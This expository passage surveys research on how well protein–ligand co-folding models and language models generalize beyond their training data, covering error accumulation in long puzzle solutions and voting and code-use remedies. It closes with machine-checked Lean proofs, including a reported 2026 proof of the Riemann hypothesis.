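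In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 2,600 real complexes published after the models' training data ended. For each complex, they searched the training data for the most similar one. Their similarity score, from 0 to 100, is high only if a ligand of similar shape and chemistry sits in a similar way in a similar pocket.

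All four models were much more accurate on complexes with a high similarity score. A docking program given the measured protein shape did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the unfamiliar complexes were not inherently harder. Even for these complexes, the models usually found the right pocket, and their errors were mainly in how they placed the ligand within it.

Copying the ligand's pose from the most similar training complex and adjusting it slightly came close to AlphaFold 3 on the most familiar complexes, at least by RMSD. The comparison favored this simple method because finding the most similar complex required knowing the measured pose. Still, it shows that a high score on familiar complexes requires little knowledge of physics.

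AlphaFold 3 scored 80.5% on the PoseBusters benchmark, but 87% of the complexes in that benchmark have a similarity above 50. Boltz-2 trained on newer data, including more than 25,000 additional entries from the Protein Data Bank. This made more of the test complexes familiar, but Boltz-2 was not noticeably better than Boltz-1 on the unfamiliar ones.

A large study of a single protein seems to show the opposite. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) compared predictions with 551 unpublished structures of ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. For the 489 with clear enough measurements, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each got about 70% of the poses right, Boltz-2 got 53%, and a docking program got 40%. AlphaFold 3's accuracy was not meaningfully related to how closely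 a ligand's chemical structure resembled any Mac1 ligand from before the training cutoff.

Kim and colleagues measured similarity by the ligands' chemical structures, while Škrinjar and colleagues measured it by how the ligands sit in their pockets. A ligand with an unfamiliar structure can still have a familiar pose. Up to 326 Mac1 ligands were public before the models' training cutoff, and the new ones bind in the same pocket through many of the same contacts. The Mac1 study is therefore good evidence that these models can handle new molecules in a well-studied pocket, a common need in drug development, but it does not test unfamiliar pockets.

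The models also missed changes in the protein's shape. In 20 of the Mac1 structures, a loop had moved by about 8 Å to open the pocket, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these openings. It found 4 of 19 cases of a smaller twist and predicted a twist in 8 cases where there was none. Many of the predicted ligands were still in the right place.

An unusual binding site can cause errors even in a familiar family of proteins. *Kinases*, the family that includes CDK2 and MEK1, usually bind drugs at or near the ATP pocket. In a small test, *Fine-Tuning DiffDock‑L for Allosteric Kinase Docking* found that AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 had larger position errors for drugs that bind elsewhere. These errors resemble the preference for the ATP pocket in the altered-protein tests, but they occurred with real drugs.

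### What related sequences add

The alignments that make predictions insensitive to mutations can also be very useful. In *MIRAGE*, Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026) ran Boltz-2 with and without an alignment on 100 proteins. Half had no relatives in PDBbind, a collection of complexes with measured binding strengths, and the other half came from families with more than 300 structures there.

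| Proteins | Correct without alignment | Correct with alignment |
|---|---|---|
| No relatives in PDBbind | 2% | 46% |
| Large families | 66% | 66% |

Adding the alignment corrected 22 of the 50 predictions for proteins without relatives and made none of the correct ones wrong. Both runs used the same model and proteins, which is strong evidence that the alignment caused the improvement. It also suggests that much of the failure came from a missing input rather than a fixed limit of the model. A protein can have few relatives with measured structures but many with known sequences, because sequences are much easier to obtain.

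All the complexes date from 2019 or earlier, so Boltz-2 may have trained on many of them. The result shows how an alignment helps with sparsely studied families, but it doesn't test the model on proteins it had never seen. Some of the remaining gap may also exist because proteins without relatives are harder cases. The docking program smina uses the same formula for every protein and received the measured protein shapes, yet it found only 62% of the poses for proteins without relatives, compared with 86% for the others.

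The benefit of an alignment was less clear for Chai-1. Its success rate rose from 22% to 33% on proteins without relatives but fell from 58% to 46% on large families. Many of its runs failed to produce a pose, so these figures come from a smaller set.

Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues also examined predictions of binding strength, which matters because a drug has to bind tightly as well as in the right place. Predictions from Nesso-1, a model designed for this task, had a correlation with measured strength of 0.11 for proteins without relatives and 0.55 for the largest families. They then looked at 643 compounds tested against a viral protein whose family had only two earlier public structures. Ranking the compounds by molecular weight gave a rank correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.49 for Nesso-1 and 0.40 for Boltz-2. This is only one protein, but it shows that molecular weight alone can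 produce a respectable correlation.

### Valid poses in the wrong place

Overlapping atoms are easy to detect without an experiment. PoseBusters, a set of automatic checks that shares its name with the benchmark, tests whether a predicted ligand has reasonable bond lengths and angles, flat rings where chemistry requires them, and the correct *chirality* (handedness). It also checks that the ligand does not overlap the protein, by requiring each ligand atom to be farther from each protein atom than 0.75 times the sum of their radii. For two carbon atoms with radii of 1.7 Å, the minimum is 2.55 Å.

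Škrinjar and colleagues found that 23% of the predictions from their four models failed this distance check and 16% had the wrong chirality. Of the accurate predictions, 67% of those for unfamiliar complexes and 72% of those for familiar ones passed every check, a difference within the margin of error. Passing the checks therefore gives little indication of whether a complex resembles the training data.

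But these checks cannot establish that a pose is correct. Suppose a model predicts the right pose, and someone slides the whole ligand 10 Å into another hollow on the protein, where it fits without any atoms overlapping. The ligand keeps its shape, so its bonds, angles, rings and chirality are still correct. It passes the same checks as before, but every atom is 10 Å from its true position, so the RMSD is 10 Å.

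Developers can make a model's outputs pass checks of physical validity. *Steering* adjusts each refinement step to reduce overlaps and distorted bonds, and it favors candidates with fewer of these problems. Boltz-1x, a steered version of Boltz-1, fixed most of the failures that Škrinjar and colleagues found, but its success rate for poses did not change, and it was still much less accurate on unfamiliar complexes.

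*Projection* corrects the atoms' positions directly. *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies it during the last 40 of 200 refinement steps. At each step, the program pushes the most badly overlapping atoms apart and moves the ligand's atoms towards the right bond lengths, angles and chirality. It limits how far any atom can move, and the model then continues from the corrected positions. The model undoes most of each correction, but what remains builds up from step to step.

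The table shows results for Boltz-2 and OpenFold-3, another co-folding model. Each percentage is based on the best of five predictions per complex.

| Model and test set | Valid before | Valid after | Ligand within 2 Å before | Ligand within 2 Å after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltz-2, PoseBusters complexes | 50.0% | 100% | 62.1% | 62.1% |
| OpenFold-3, PoseBusters complexes | 58.5% | 100% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
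| OpenFold-3, PoseBusters single proteins | 85.8% | 100% | 81.7% | 81.0% |
| Boltz-2, Boltz test set | 60.8% | 100% | 61.9% | 61.9% |

Projection made a valid structure available for every complex without noticeably changing the accuracy. In the first row, about 38% of the ligands were still in the wrong place. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues explain this difference by noting that the program already has the atoms' radii and the ligand's bonds when it makes a prediction, so it can check validity, but it would need an experiment to check accuracy.

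In one reported case, steering made all five Boltz-2 predictions settle on the same pose, which was physically plausible but wrong. In the tests on CDK2, overlapping atoms were a visible sign that ATP no longer fitted. A correction that moved the atoms slightly apart might remove that warning while leaving ATP in the pocket.

Valid structures still matter because chemists often use them in further calculations that overlapping atoms would ruin. Small corrections repaired many of the structures that failed a check, so a failed check does not mean the whole pose is wrong.

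Accuracy and validity can also improve together. *Pearl* (Dobles, Jovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a co-folding model from Genesis Molecular AI, trained on real complexes and many artificial ones generated with physics-based methods. On recent complexes from Škrinjar and colleagues' benchmark, at least one of the model's five poses was within 2 Å in 85.9% of cases, and at least one was both within 2 Å and valid in 85.2%. AlphaFold 3 reached 74.4% on the combined measure. Part of Pearl's design guarantees that rotating the input rotates the output, but this symmetry, like the one in the orbit networks, doesn't determine whether a pose is right.

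Pearl's accuracy rose with the amount of artificial training data. Adding such data brings more cases inside the training range, as would the proposal to train weather models on simulated storms. The overall score does not measure how well this works for unfamiliar complexes, because about three quarters of the ligands in the full benchmark have a similarity above 50.

### When repeated predictions agree

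A chemist with a new target can't calculate Škrinjar and colleagues' similarity score, because it requires the measured pose. Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, tested an alternative that uses only the predictions. They ran each of seven models 25 times per complex and measured how closely that model's poses agreed with each other.

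The score uses the RMSD between each pose and the three other poses most similar to it. It caps these distances at 2 Å, divides them by 2 Å and subtracts their average from 1. The score is at least 0.9 if every pose has three others within 0.2 Å, and 0 if no two poses are within 2 Å of each other.

Agreement predicted accuracy well. Among the tenth of cases with the highest agreement, 96.1% of the selected poses were correct and valid, compared with 5.8% among the tenth with the lowest. Agreement distinguished successes from failures with an AUC of 0.866 (0.5 is guessing), compared with 0.757 for the confidence score ipTM and 0.771 for similarity to the training data.

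Agreement was also informative when it conflicted with similarity. When agreement was high and similarity low, 82% of the selected poses were correct, compared with 31% when agreement was low and similarity high. One complex had a similarity of 4.6, yet every model tested on it got all 25 poses right. Low similarity to known structures is a reason for caution, but some unfamiliar complexes are easy to predict.

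Confidence scores were much less useful for choosing among the 25 poses. The pose with the highest ipTM was correct 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for a randomly chosen pose. One reason is that in about three quarters of cases the poses were either all correct or all wrong, so the choice made no difference.

These results come from real complexes in which the ligand was known to bind. Even among these, about 4% of the selected poses in the highest tenth were wrong, because a model can produce the same wrong pose every time. Nobody has shown that the score would detect a ligand that does not bind.

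Different models can agree and still be wrong, for the same reason that similar networks fitted to one curve can. Masters and colleagues reversed the character of the side chains in the CDK2 pocket where ATP binds. All four models they tested still placed ATP in the pocket, but it never stayed there in the simulations. The models had learned from many of the same structures, including CDK2 with ATP in that pocket.

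## Puzzles that need more steps than the training examples

A short program can check every step of a solution to a puzzle, whereas chemists need an experiment to find out whether a predicted pose is right. The textbook *An Introduction to Discrete Mathematics* (2026) describes the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which n disks of different sizes start on the first of three pegs, with the smallest on top. The goal is to move them all to the third peg. Each move takes the top disk from one peg and puts it on another, and no disk may lie on a smaller one.

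A position is legal if the disks on each peg are in order of size. Taking away a top disk leaves the others in order, and so does adding a disk to a peg where all the disks are larger. A legal move from a legal position therefore always leads to another legal position, and by induction so does any sequence of legal moves, however long.

A program can easily check whether each move in a Tower of Hanoi solution is legal. The one described in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the named disk is on top of its peg and that the disk it lands on, if any, is larger. The program also has to check the final position, because a legal sequence may never reach the goal, for example if it only moves the smallest disk back and forth between two pegs.

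A player can always undo a legal move in the Tower of Hanoi, but in Checkers Jumping a legal move can make the puzzle unsolvable. Checkers Jumping starts with n red checkers on the left of a row, n blue ones on the right and one empty space between them, and the goal is to swap the colors. Red checkers move only right and blue ones only left, either by sliding into the empty space or by jumping over one checker of the other color into it. With two of each, the row is R R _ B B. Sliding one red checker and then the other is legal, but it gives _ R R B B, where no checker can move.

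### How step errors compound

In the Tower of Hanoi, the largest of n disks can move to the third peg only when the other n − 1 are all on the second. The shortest solution therefore moves those n − 1 disks to the second peg, moves the largest disk once, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1. This gives 1, 3, 7 and 15 moves for one to four disks. In general, M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1, so ten disks take 1,023 moves.

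Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of getting each move wrong. Its chance of getting all 1,023 moves of the ten-disk puzzle right is 0.999 to the power 1,023, or about 36%. With eight disks the chance is 77%, and with twelve it is 2%.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, that every move has the same error rate, and that a single error ruins the solution. A model that corrects its mistakes would do better than 36%. However low its average error rate, a model that always fails in one particular position would never solve a puzzle whose solution passes through that position.

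### Chains of steps that were not in the training data

A *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can extend such chains. They trained small models from scratch on strings of letters so that they would know exactly what the training data contained.

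The problems used two operations. "Shift" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Rotate" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the string after the first operation and then the answer.

The models got everything right on pairs of operations they had seen in training. Models trained on three of the four possible pairs got the fourth completely right only 0.01% of the time, although they had seen both of its operations. Models trained only on "shift, shift" got none of the other pairs right. The table lists separate scores for the intermediate steps and the answers.

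| Pairs in training | Pair in test | Steps right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except "rotate, rotate" | Rotate, rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except "shift, shift" | Shift, shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Only "shift, rotate" | Rotate, shift | 0% | 100% |
| Only "rotate, shift" | Shift, rotate | 0% | 100% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute these results to the models falling back on the most similar pair they knew. Shifting APPLE by 13 places twice should give APPLE again. A model that uses "shift, rotate" instead writes NCCYR, which is the right intermediate string, and then CCYRN. In the last two rows, the models applied the operations in the wrong order, but the order doesn't affect the final string, so grading only the answers would have given them a perfect score.

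Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three and five letters, often because they added or dropped letters to match the length of the working they had seen in training. Models trained on problems with a fixed number of operations failed when that number changed. Inserting, deleting or replacing a token in the prompt also reduced accuracy, and insertions reduced it most.

Further training quickly repaired the models, and having the missing pair in about 15 of every 100,000 examples was generally enough.

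Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning depends on how far a question is from the training data, not on a model's design or size. The pattern was similar in models with 62,000 to 3 billion weights, and in two existing models with 8 and 14 billion weights after fine-tuning on the same kind of data. This is good evidence about models trained on only a few combinations of two operations. Such data doesn't show that operations can be combined freely, whereas a large model's training data contains many examples of familiar steps in new combinations. They also acknowledge that the training data of most large commercial models is secret, which makes it hard to measure how far any question is from it.

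Their theorem does not close this gap. It gives an upper bound on the test error that rises with the distance between the training and test data. When the two have no problems in common, as with a missing pair, the bound is at least twice the largest possible error, so it does not rule out any test result. A model's design also matters in some tasks, such as long addition, where Mamba extrapolated much further than transformers trained on the same examples.

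### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

The best-known experiment with large models comes from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested models trained to write long chains of thought, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on the Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping and two other puzzles. The models made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

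Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point the chains of thought became shorter, even though the models had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not prevent the drop in accuracy. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiment was at fault. In River Crossing, one of the other puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river under certain restrictions. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet the researchers had counted every attempt at these sizes as a failure. This objection is correct, but it doesn't affect the other three puzzles.

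Lawsen also argues that long solutions can exceed the models' output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for twelve disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for thirteen takes 82,000, which is over the limit. But most of the models collapsed before nine disks, where a full solution takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen therefore suggests that the models cut their answers short, and quotes one that stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". This probably explains some of the failures, but Lawsen does not report how many.

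When Lawsen asked models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though there were few trials. The program prints all 32,767 moves. This is strong evidence that the models could produce the right rule, but not that they could have derived it without having seen it, since the puzzle is a standard programming exercise.

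A sudden collapse is also weak evidence of a wrong rule. Utsho and colleagues hypothesize that accuracy should fall gradually if a model has a genuine algorithm and abruptly if it relies on pattern matching. But a model with the right rule can also collapse abruptly, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. With a constant error rate of 0.1% per move, its rate of fully correct solutions would fall from 77% at eight disks to 2% at twelve.

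### Small errors that add up

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested whether models fail even when they are given the rule. They asked three models for the first c moves of the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi solution and told them exactly how to find each move. For example, move 12 is 1100 in binary, and the rightmost 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. They also scrambled the disks' labels so that a memorized solution would not help. Accuracy still collapsed when c was large.

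Their explanation is that attention always gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens. These small errors build up over a long text, and the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. They assume that the errors tend to push in the same direction, so the typical total grows in proportion to the number of steps. In one simple case of their formula, the accuracy is

1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

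where c is the number of steps and r measures how noisy the model is. The table compares this formula, with r set to one in a million, with a constant independent error rate chosen to give the same accuracy at 1,000 steps.

| Steps | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | 100% |
| 500 | 80% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 63% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 22% |
| 4,000 | 16% | 6% |

When errors accumulate, a model looks almost perfect on short tasks and then quickly gets worse on longer ones, even though its method has not changed. In tests with 200,000 prompts, Raju and Netrapalli found that their full formula fit the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on nearly all of the eight tasks. The formula for independent errors did not fit well.

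Gemini 2.5 Pro was the clear exception on ordinary addition, where its errors followed no regular pattern. When the researchers prompted it to follow a single digit-by-digit procedure, its accuracy matched the formula. They suspect it had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

A good fit is only indirect evidence for the mechanism, because the full formula has two adjustable numbers and can fit many falling curves. A version in which the errors partly cancel out fitted about as well. An experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash gives better evidence. The researchers asked the model to label each digit with its place value before multiplying, which should make it easier to attend to the right digit. With these labels, Flash was more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

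### When voting removes errors

If errors are random, a model can reduce them by repeating each step and taking the majority answer. If it gets a step wrong 8% of the time, the chance that most of 11 independent attempts are wrong is less than 1 in 10,000. But if it gets a step wrong 60% of the time, with the same wrong answer each time, the majority will be wrong about 75% of the time with 11 attempts and about 98% of the time with 101.

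In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found both situations. For each move, they started a new prompt containing the solution method and the current position. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% in any position. This helps explain how Meyerson and colleagues had earlier used single steps and voting to complete a Tower of Hanoi solution of more than a million moves without an error.

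In Checkers Jumping, by contrast, GPT-5.2 with voting and a low reasoning setting solved the puzzle every time with 14 checkers of each color, never with 15, and 96% of the time with 16. The solutions take 224, 255 and 288 moves, so length alone can't explain the failure at 15.

The failures came from a few positions in which the model was wrong more than half the time, and these positions differed between models. When o4-mini failed, it usually chose the right move but wrote down the resulting row incorrectly, typically by leaving out one checker from a long run of the same color. GPT-5.2 tended to add one.

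GPT-5.2 could often get through these positions if it started earlier. In its hardest position with 15 checkers of each color, it was right half the time when prompted from that position and every time when prompted from two moves earlier. Pushkin and Abbé therefore had the model write eight moves at a time from the current and previous positions whenever its single-step attempts disagreed, and they counted votes only from sequences that matched the moves already made. This raised its success rate with 15 checkers of each color from 0% to 100%, but used about 7.8 million tokens per solution instead of 1.4 million.

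### Frontier models with and without code

Newer models still fail on long tasks when they have to do all the work in text. In Utsho and colleagues' tests, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed the fourth difficulty level of the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro failed that level but lasted longer than the others in Checkers Jumping, so success on one puzzle did not reliably predict success on another.

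*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested two more recent models, Opus 4.8 and Sol 5.6, with and without the ability to run code. Each problem had a hidden list of conditions, such as "switch 4 is on, and data bits 2, 7 and 9 are all 1". The model received 32 examples, each labeled 1 if an odd number of the conditions held and 0 otherwise. It also received the first g conditions and had to work out which three of the 12 data bits appeared in the next one. There are 220 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 0.5% of the time.

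To solve the problem, the model has to find out which known conditions hold in each example and remove their effect on the label. With 255 known conditions, that means up to 32 × 255 = 8,160 checks. The table shows how many answers were right.

| Known conditions | Opus 4.8, no code | Opus 4.8, code | Sol 5.6, no code | Sol 5.6, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
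| 127 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
| 255 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 |

(Server errors prevented four more of Sol 5.6's attempts with code.)

With code, the model only has to write the method once, and the computer carries out the thousands of checks. This helps only if the program runs. After two smaller Qwen models solved a problem with code, the researchers left the working program in the conversation but turned off code execution. On the next condition, both models did no better than guessing, even with three chances to revise their answers.

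Small Qwen models without special training in reasoning improved when they could run code, but they still got worse as the number of conditions grew. The problem suits code unusually well, because a short program can solve it exactly. These results show that Opus 4.8 and Sol 5.6 could find a method that works for far longer problems than they could work through in text, but not how well they would do on a long task that nobody can reduce to a program.

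### Short examples that teach longer chains

Training can also make models better at long chains of steps. Developers often use *reinforcement learning*, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The reward may depend only on the final answer, so the model has to find useful intermediate steps by itself.

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied which training problems make this possible. In their theoretical task, the model receives the shuffled links of two separate chains and a starting point on one of them, and must name the end of that chain. They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer learns to follow the links one by one if enough of its training problems start near the end of a chain. It can then follow chains of any length the task allows, from any starting point. If every problem starts far from the end,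 the training time needed grows exponentially with the chain's length.

This happens because errors compound. Suppose an untrained model follows each link correctly 80% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random place, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. From three links away, it earns the reward with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8³, or about 75.6%. If training raises the 80% to 81%, this becomes 76.6%, a difference large enough to learn from. From 50 links away, the same improvement raises the success rate by only about 0.0006 percentage points, so the reward barely reflects it.

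The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an existing language model with 3 billion weights, to solve systems of equations in which some variables depend on others. They tested it on problems of difficulty 15, where difficulty measures how much reasoning a problem needs.

| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

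The model trained on problems of difficulty 1 to 10 did far better at difficulty 15 than the model trained only on difficulty 15. A second experiment used a different starting model and tested it at difficulty 20. The model scored 43% after training only on the hardest problems, 79% after training on difficulties 1 to 17, and 85% after training on difficulties 1 to 20.

An accuracy of 52.9% without simple examples is not the complete failure of generalization that Ran-Milo and colleagues describe. Training on very simple problems alone did not work either. The experiments support mixing easy and moderately hard problems in training. They cover one kind of problem and reach only one and a half times the difficulty seen in training, so they do not show how far a model trained this way could generalize.

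To see what method the model had learned, the researchers also trained it on a version of the puzzle with a single chain of variables and used a language model to classify 100 of its correct solutions. In 98 of them, the trained model traced the chain back from the target variable and then computed the values in order. This is better evidence of a general rule than accuracy alone, since the letter experiments showed that a model can reach the right answer through incorrect steps.

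### Telling a wrong rule from faulty execution

Accuracy can fall on longer problems because a model learned the wrong rule or because it carries out the right one unreliably, and the fall alone doesn't show which. A model that computed quus instead of plus would be perfect up to a threshold and wrong beyond it, but a model that follows the right rule and accumulates errors can produce a very similar accuracy curve.

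The errors are more informative. It helps to find the first wrong step and rerun the model from just before it many times, with some randomness in its outputs. If the model is usually right and its errors vary, the rule is probably sound but applied unreliably. If it keeps making the same error, at least part of the rule is probably wrong. In the letter experiments, a wrong answer such as CCYRN even shows which other rule produced it.

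GPT-5.2's trouble in Checkers Jumping falls between the two. It made the same mistakes repeatedly, so it had a faulty way of copying long rows, at least from certain starting positions. But copying a row is a separate task from choosing a move, so it is worth testing separately how a model chooses a move and how it writes the new position, as Pushkin and Abbé did with o4-mini.

Another test is to supply the method in the prompt. If accuracy stays the same, ignorance of the method was probably not the main problem. The models Raju and Netrapalli tested failed on long lists of moves despite having a complete method, which suggests they had trouble carrying it out. If accuracy improves, the model may have lacked the method or, like Gemini 2.5 Pro on addition, may have been using several different methods.

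Asking the model to write a program that solves the puzzle tests whether it knows the rule, while requiring it to carry out almost none of the steps. Researchers can then run the program on problems of many sizes, including ones far larger than those the model fails to solve in text. If the program is wrong, the model may not know the rule. A correct program shows that the model can state the rule, but it may still follow a different one when it writes out the moves itself.

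Random mistakes and wrong rules also need different remedies. Voting, shorter prompts and running code can help a model that has learned the right rule but makes random mistakes when applying it. They don't correct a rule that is wrong in the same way every time, and running a program based on that rule produces wrong answers more reliably. Correcting the rule requires different training examples or a different method. In either case, a program that checks the moves and the final position can reject a bad solution even if no one knows why the model failed. Proof checkers do the same for mathematical arguments.

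## Mathematical patterns and machine-checked proofs

Some patterns in arithmetic hold for hundreds of millions of cases and then fail. The mathematician George Pólya proposed one in 1919. He conjectured that for any n from 2 onwards, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three prime factors and 10 = 2 × 5 has two. Of the numbers from 1 to 10, five have an odd number of prime factors (2, 3, 5, 7 and 8) and five have an even number, including 1, which has zero.

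George Pólya conjectured that, for every n from 2 upward, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This is true for every n from 2 to 906,150,256. At 906,150,257, the numbers with an even number of prime factors outnumber the others by 453,075,129 to 453,075,128. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that a counterexample exists, and Minoru Tanaka found the smallest one in 1980.

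A second pattern holds over a much longer range. Mathematicians write π(x) for the number of primes up to x and estimate it with li(x), the area under the curve 1/ln t up to x. The estimate is slightly too high for every x from 2 up that anyone has checked. It exceeds the true count by about 130 at a million and 38,263 at a trillion, and Jan Büthe confirmed the pattern up to 10¹⁹. Yet John Littlewood proved in 1914 that π(x) overtakes li(x) infinitely often. Nobody has computed a specific x where this happens, but Carter Bays and Richard Hudson showed in 2000 that there are some near 1.398 × 10³¹⁶.

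Littlewood's proof also explains why checking is so misleading. The estimate is typically too high by about √x/ln x, which is roughly 36,000 at a trillion. Irregularities in the primes sometimes raise the count by that amount times a constant times ln ln ln x. The triple logarithm grows without limit, so the count eventually exceeds the estimate, but the triple logarithm is only about 1.3 at 10¹⁹ and 1.9 at 10³¹⁶.

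### From true axioms to true theorems

A proof can cover infinitely many cases without checking them one by one. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives a definition that goes back to David Hilbert. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier lines. If those lines are A and "if A, then B", the new line is B. Here is a proof with three lines, taking the first two as axioms:

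1. 10⁴⁰⁰ is even.
2. If 10⁴⁰⁰ is even, then 10⁴⁰⁰ + 2 is even.
3. 10⁴⁰⁰ + 2 is even.

Modus ponens preserves truth. "If A, then B" is false when A is true and B is false, so if A and "if A, then B" are both true, B must be true.

If the axioms are true, then by induction so is every line of every such proof. Logicians call this property *soundness*. The first line has nothing before it, so it must be an axiom. If all the lines so far are true, the next one is either an axiom or follows from them by the rule, so it is true too. Practical systems have more rules, but the argument is the same, with one case for each rule.

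Soundness is a closure property, like the closure of the even numbers under addition, but it guarantees much more because the property each step preserves is truth. If the premises are true, the last line is true, however long the proof is and however large or strange its numbers are. Errors don't build up as they do when a language model works through a long puzzle, because the rule preserves truth every time rather than 99.9% of the time.

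### A checker that need not trust the author

All of this assumes that each line follows from earlier ones, and people make mistakes about that. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a *formal proof* as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that mathematicians use computers. The most popular system among mathematicians is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Its library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems.

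In Lean, each statement is a *type*, and a proof of it is an object of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To get the third line of the example above, Lean applies the function from line 2 to the proof from line 1. Lean checks a proof by working out the type of the finished object and comparing it with the statement.

People rarely write these objects in full. They write shorter commands that other programs expand. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean accepts a proof only after a small component, the *kernel*, has checked the result. If a person makes a mistake, the expanding program has a bug, or an AI model guesses badly, the object has the wrong type and the kernel rejects it. The check doesn't depend on whether the problem is within the model's training range or whether the model's confidence is reliable, though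 an unreliable model may waste a lot of time.

This separation became very useful in 2026, when AI took over much of the work of writing formal proofs. Hales notes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

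### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function ζ(s), which takes complex numbers as input and contains information about the primes. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x, π(x), differs from the estimate li(x) by less than √x·ln x/(8π) for every x from 2,657 upwards. When x is a trillion, this limit is about 1.1 million, and the actual difference is 38,263.

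For a long time, the main evidence for the hypothesis was that every computed zero was where it predicts. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) describes a Lean proof that the hypothesis holds up to a height of 10⁸ (height is the size of a zero's imaginary part). The proof took 66 million lines of code, excluding documentation and blank lines, and more than 240,000 processor-hours. Given how Pólya's conjecture failed, even this proof was only limited evidence about zeros at greater heights.

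A week after that post, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof covering every height. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Alpöge had seen two very different ideas work together in a simpler problem, and he guided the search towards a setting where they might do so again. Claude then found much of the rest, and by his account he could not keep up with it near the end. He released only the Lean code because the written version was more than 250,000 pages long and he considered it unreadable.

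*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three parts. The first and hardest proves an upper limit on certain weighted sums over primes, throughout intervals that start arbitrarily far out. The second shows that a zero with real part greater than 1/2 would push those sums past the limit, so no such zero exists. The third uses the symmetry of the zeta function, under which a zero with real part less than 1/2 would require another with real part greater than 1/2.

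The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof as correct, based on four checks. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal statement, which was Mathlib's own. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the export. The export is plain data, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered with these checkers.

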